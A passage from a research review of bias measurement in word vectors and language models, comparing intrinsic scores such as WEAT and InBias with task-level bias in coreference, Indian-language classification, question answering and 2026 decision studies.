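| Coreference, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech, fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

For coreference, matching the words raised the correlation from almost zero to very strong. Matching worked as well for fastText as for word2vec, so shared word fragments can't be the main reason the correlation was so weak before.

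However, the experiment changed two things at once, because Katô and Miyao used the task's words both to measure the bias and to alter the vectors. In the comparison with the standard lists, they altered the vectors using words related to those lists, which may have left the vectors for the jobs in WinoBias almost unchanged. The strong correlation shows that pushing "physician" away from "she" affects both WEAT and the coreference system, but not that WEAT could rank vectors that differ only because they come from different texts.

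A low score also does not guarantee equal treatment. Even when WEAT was zero, a performance gap of about 0.1 remained on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The tasks may differ because a coreference system has to link a pronoun to a job, which is close to what WEAT measures, while whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole sentence. A hateful word can appear in a harmless tweet. Katô and Miyao suggest this explanation but didn't test it. It would also fit the Hindi search for biased sentences, where much depends on whom an adjective describes and what the rest of the sentence means.

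The data used to measure bias inside a model matters too. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, studied classifiers that predict people's occupations from short English biographies. The classifiers used RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. Some were trained on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, and others on biographies without words like "he" and "she".

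The internal measure was how easily a second classifier could extract a person's gender from the model's vectors. When the researchers computed it on the biographies, it correlated strongly with one measure of unequal predictions (r² = 0.567). When they computed it on WinoBias sentences, the relationship almost disappeared (r² = 0.025). A gender score is a different measure, but it faces a similar problem if it comes from a template like "This is ___" but the system reads newspaper articles.

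Measures of behaviour can also be unstable. Orgad and Belinkov correlated the gap in precision between men and women in each occupation with the occupation's share of women. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test data, but −0.80 or −0.89 when they repeated or removed biographies to get equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. Precision depends on how many people in the test data actually have the occupation, so a classifier can look biased in either direction depending on who is in the test data. A weak correlation between vectors and behaviour may therefore be partly due to the behavioural measure.

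### Hindi, Bengali and Telugu vectors

In *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021) measured bias both in word vectors and in a task for three Indian languages. They used fastText vectors and word lists that included occupations and 44 adjectives in Hindi, 43 in Bengali and 54 in Telugu. The Hindi adjectives include the words for "tough", "clean" and "heavy". All the listed words have the same form for men and women, which avoids differences in adjective endings.

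Their measure of bias in the vectors, InBias, is

InBias = (1/N) × Σ | dis(mᵢ, M) − dis(fᵢ, F) |

Here mᵢ and fᵢ are the male and female forms of word i, M and F are lists of words for men and women, N is the number of words, and dis is the average of 1 minus the cosine. When a word has only one form, mᵢ and fᵢ are the same, and its term is the absolute difference between its average cosine with M and its average cosine with F. InBias therefore measures how far words lean toward men or women on average, regardless of direction. There is no separate result for adjectives.

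The task was to predict people's occupations from biographies. Its measure, ExBias, is the average gap in accuracy across K occupations:

ExBias = (1/K) × Σ | accuracy for men − accuracy for women |

Bansal and colleagues then removed gender from the vectors. For each language, they ran principal component analysis on ten word pairs, such as "husband" and "wife", to find four gender directions, and deleted these directions from every word's vector.

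| Language | InBias before → after | ExBias before → after, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.014 → 0.000 | 7.47 → 7.45 |
| Hindi | 0.015 → 0.008 | 6.76 → 7.76 |
| Bengali | 0.016 → 0.011 | 7.56 → 7.52 |
| Telugu | 0.040 → 0.018 | 7.50 → 7.28 |

Bias in the vectors fell substantially in every language, but the accuracy gap hardly changed in three and grew in Hindi. Before debiasing, Telugu had almost three times as much bias in its vectors as English, but nearly the same accuracy gap.

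Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected this method to fail and had avoided it in their own experiments. Deleting a gender direction removes the association that WEAT detects, but words with similar stereotypes remain close to each other, so a system can still pick up the stereotype from a word's neighbours.

To treat two languages at once, Bansal and colleagues first used a bilingual dictionary to align the languages' word vectors in a common space. The languages' gender directions overlapped little. Removing the main English direction changed the Hindi words' position along the main Hindi direction by only 14% on average, where 100% would be complete removal, and removing the Bengali direction changed it by 13%. The team therefore pooled the pairs from both languages and removed the four strongest directions. In a second version, they took the same number of directions from each language,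 in case one language dominated.

Across the 12 combinations of languages, pooling the pairs reduced InBias by more than half on average but ExBias by only about 4%. The gap in accuracy increased in three of Bansal and colleagues' 24 comparisons, although they write that both versions always reduced it. They don't report how much the gap varies between training runs, so changes of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

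ExBias also exaggerates small differences, because gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. Suppose a classifier is equally accurate for men and women, at 65%, and the test data contain 100 men and 100 women in an occupation. Chance alone would still produce an average measured gap of about 5 points. Some of the 7 or 8 points in the table may come from this effect, depending on the size of the test data.

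The greatest weakness is the biographies. Bansal and colleagues found no suitable collection in Indian languages, so they translated English ones with Google Translate. They removed names and pronouns, but Hindi verbs can still reveal a person's gender. If the English text didn't indicate gender, Google Translate might have used masculine verb endings by default or endings that matched a stereotype about the occupation. Either would make the Hindi results partly a test of Google Translate. The biographies also describe people on the English-language web, who may have little in common with the people described in Hindi text.

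### What encoders predict after Indian names

Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, tested encoders on their predictions, without using their word vectors directly. They gave the models sentences like "[name] likes to ___" with Indian men's and women's names, and checked whether the predicted words differed by gender. Native speakers had corrected the templates, 14 in each of six Indian languages. The score runs from 0, where no predictions are associated with gender, to 1, where all of them are.

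| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| XLM-R | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| IndicBERT (2020 version) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

Any difference in predictions counts toward these high scores, whether or not it reflects a stereotype. A model that predicts "sing" after women's names and "travel" after men's could score as high as one that predicts "cook" and "lead". Grammar may also contribute in Hindi. The Hindi verb in "likes to" is masculine or feminine, so the researchers needed a separate template for each gender, and the model's predictions could depend on the verb ending instead of the name. Bengali verbs don't mark gender, yet the Bengali scores are even higher, so grammar can't be the only cause of such differences. The languages aren't strictly comparable, though, because the test used 164 pairs of names in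 Hindi and only 33 in Bengali.

The researchers also tried to reduce the differences by training the models further on pairs of sentences with the genders swapped, such as "The doctor went to his home" and "The doctor went to her home". Training XLM-R on English sentences lowered its English score from 0.78 to 0.61 but left its Hindi score at 0.83, just as correcting for English did little for Hindi with the gender directions of Bansal and colleagues. Adding Hindi sentences lowered the Hindi score to 0.74.

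### Answering questions in Indian languages

A score for predicted words still doesn't show how a system answers questions. In *BharatBBQ*, Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested this in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and four other Indian languages. They collected stereotypes from earlier research and from 241 responses to an open questionnaire, then wrote short passages and questions about them. The dataset has 49,108 examples per language, covering gender, caste, religion and other categories.

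For example, a passage might mention a man and a woman who took a mathematics exam, and the question might be "Who failed?" The passage doesn't include the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". A second question might be "Who did well?" Other passages do include the answer, to test whether the model gives it even when it contradicts the stereotype.

Tomar and colleagues use two scores for the questions without an answer:

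bias score = (times the model picks the stereotyped group − times it picks the other group) / number of questions

stereotypical bias score = (times it picks the stereotyped group for the negative question + times it picks the other group for the opposite question) / number of questions

In the exam example, the stereotyped group is women. The table shows how four imaginary models would score if half the questions asked who failed and half asked who did well.

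| Model's behaviour | Bias score | Stereotypical bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "unknown" | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the woman | 1 | 0.5 |
| Always picks the woman for "failed" and the man for "did well" | 0 | 1 |
| Always picks one of the two at random | 0 | 0.5 |

The bias score does not detect the bias of the model in the third row, which follows the stereotype every time. The stereotypical bias score does, but it also gives 0.5 to a model that guesses. On the questions about gender in English, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 0.03 and a stereotypical bias score of 0.52, close to what random guessing would give. Tomar and colleagues note that Llama rarely answered "unknown" in English. The result is better evidence of guessing than of stereotypes about women.

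When the prompt included two worked examples, Llama's stereotypical bias score on these questions fell from 0.52 to 0.17, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.10 to 0. The examples don't change a model's stored word vectors, so a score computed from those vectors couldn't have predicted the improvement.

Averaged over all categories, nearly every model had a higher bias score in Indian languages than in English. On questions without an answer, Gemma scored 0.025 in English and 0.15 in Bengali. The models also understood the Indian languages less well, but random guessing would give a bias score of zero, so poor comprehension can't explain the higher scores by itself. A preference for one group's name regardless of the question could explain them. The models came from five families of small open models that were dated by 2026, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems.

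### Missing knowledge and IndicBERT's zero yield

The Goan test by Barbosa and colleagues uses whole statements instead of single words. On this test, IndicBERT v2 was biased towards stereotypes in English but not in Konkani, although it processed Konkani well. The researchers conclude that the model lacks knowledge of Goan society. In English, its score was 20.1 points lower for groups known mainly in Goa, such as the Tarvottis (seafarers), than for groups known throughout India, such as Hindus.

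However, IndicBERT v2's overall score of 49.2% in Konkani combines results that point in opposite directions. The model preferred the stereotype in 65.5% of pairs about occupations but only 33.3% of pairs about language groups, and both figures differ significantly from 50%. The model has associations with these groups in Konkani, but they don't consistently match local stereotypes.

A similar gap in what the model learned could explain why adjectives chosen with IndicBERT v2 yielded no biased sentences in Hindi. If the model had learned no stereotypes about women, its scores would select adjectives more or less at random. Those adjectives would then yield about as many biased sentences as any others, which could well be close to none.

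This explanation is possible but not very likely. IndicBERT v2 was trained on a large amount of Hindi text, and stereotypes about women are much more widespread in India than stereotypes about Tarvottis. mBERT, which was trained on less Hindi text, had the higher yield, the opposite of what one would expect if lack of knowledge were the problem. But the gap between the two yields may be due to chance. The Goan test can't settle the question because it has no Hindi sentences and only 12 gender pairs. IndicBERT v2 preferred the stereotype in seven of the 12 in both English and Konkani, which is consistent with having no preference.

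A more direct check would be to score the 14 stereotyped adjectives from Malik and colleagues with IndicBERT v2. If the women's adjectives leaned female, the model would have learned at least these stereotypes, and something else, such as the threshold or the sentences, would have to explain the low yield. Researchers could also test the model on the Hindi part of IndiBias, a set of paired sentences about Indian stereotypes.

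### Models in 2026

Most of these experiments used static vectors or encoders from before 2023. The systems most people use in 2026 generate text and have had further training to follow instructions. This training can change how an association affects their output without removing the association.

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether a model's associations predict its decisions, using eight models in August 2026. The study is about social class and uses Chilean surnames, some of which are common among the elite. The measure of association was how each model divided 100 points between possible backgrounds for a surname, such as more and less prestigious universities. The measure of behaviour was how the same model scored 192 invented profiles of people applying for a job, a university place, a research fellowship or legal aid. Each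 profile appeared with an elite surname and with an ordinary one, and everything else stayed the same.

The table shows how many more points for high status the elite surnames received and by how many standard deviations they changed a profile's score.

| Model | Association | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.002 |
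| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −0.034 |

The correlation between association and the raw difference in scores was 0.201 (p = 0.633). With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this result proves little by itself. The results for individual models are more convincing. Gemini and Claude had the strongest associations but almost no difference in their decisions. For five of the eight models, the study could rule out an effect larger than 0.1 standard deviations. Across 80 comparisons of individual surname pairs within the models, the correlation was only 0.065.

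Rarity alone might have triggered the association, so the study also included rare surnames with no link to the elite. All eight models gave the elite surnames more high-status points than these. When the models could decline to guess, four of them declined every time, although they had answered when forced to.

The profiles contained clear evidence about each applicant, so a stereotype had little chance to affect the result. The study also tested instructions that did not specify how to weight the evidence, and again found no reliable advantage for elite surnames. A vaguer task, such as writing a reference letter, might give a different result.

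The study measured prompted answers about class and didn't examine word vectors or gender. Still, if a model's own answer about a surname doesn't predict its decisions, it would be unwise to assume that the position of *gharelu* ("domestic") in mBERT predicts how a different model treats women. To test this, researchers could adapt the design to Hindi by giving identical profiles men's and women's names. They would have to write the profiles without gendered verbs and adjectives, or the grammar would reveal the applicant's gender even in the version with no name.
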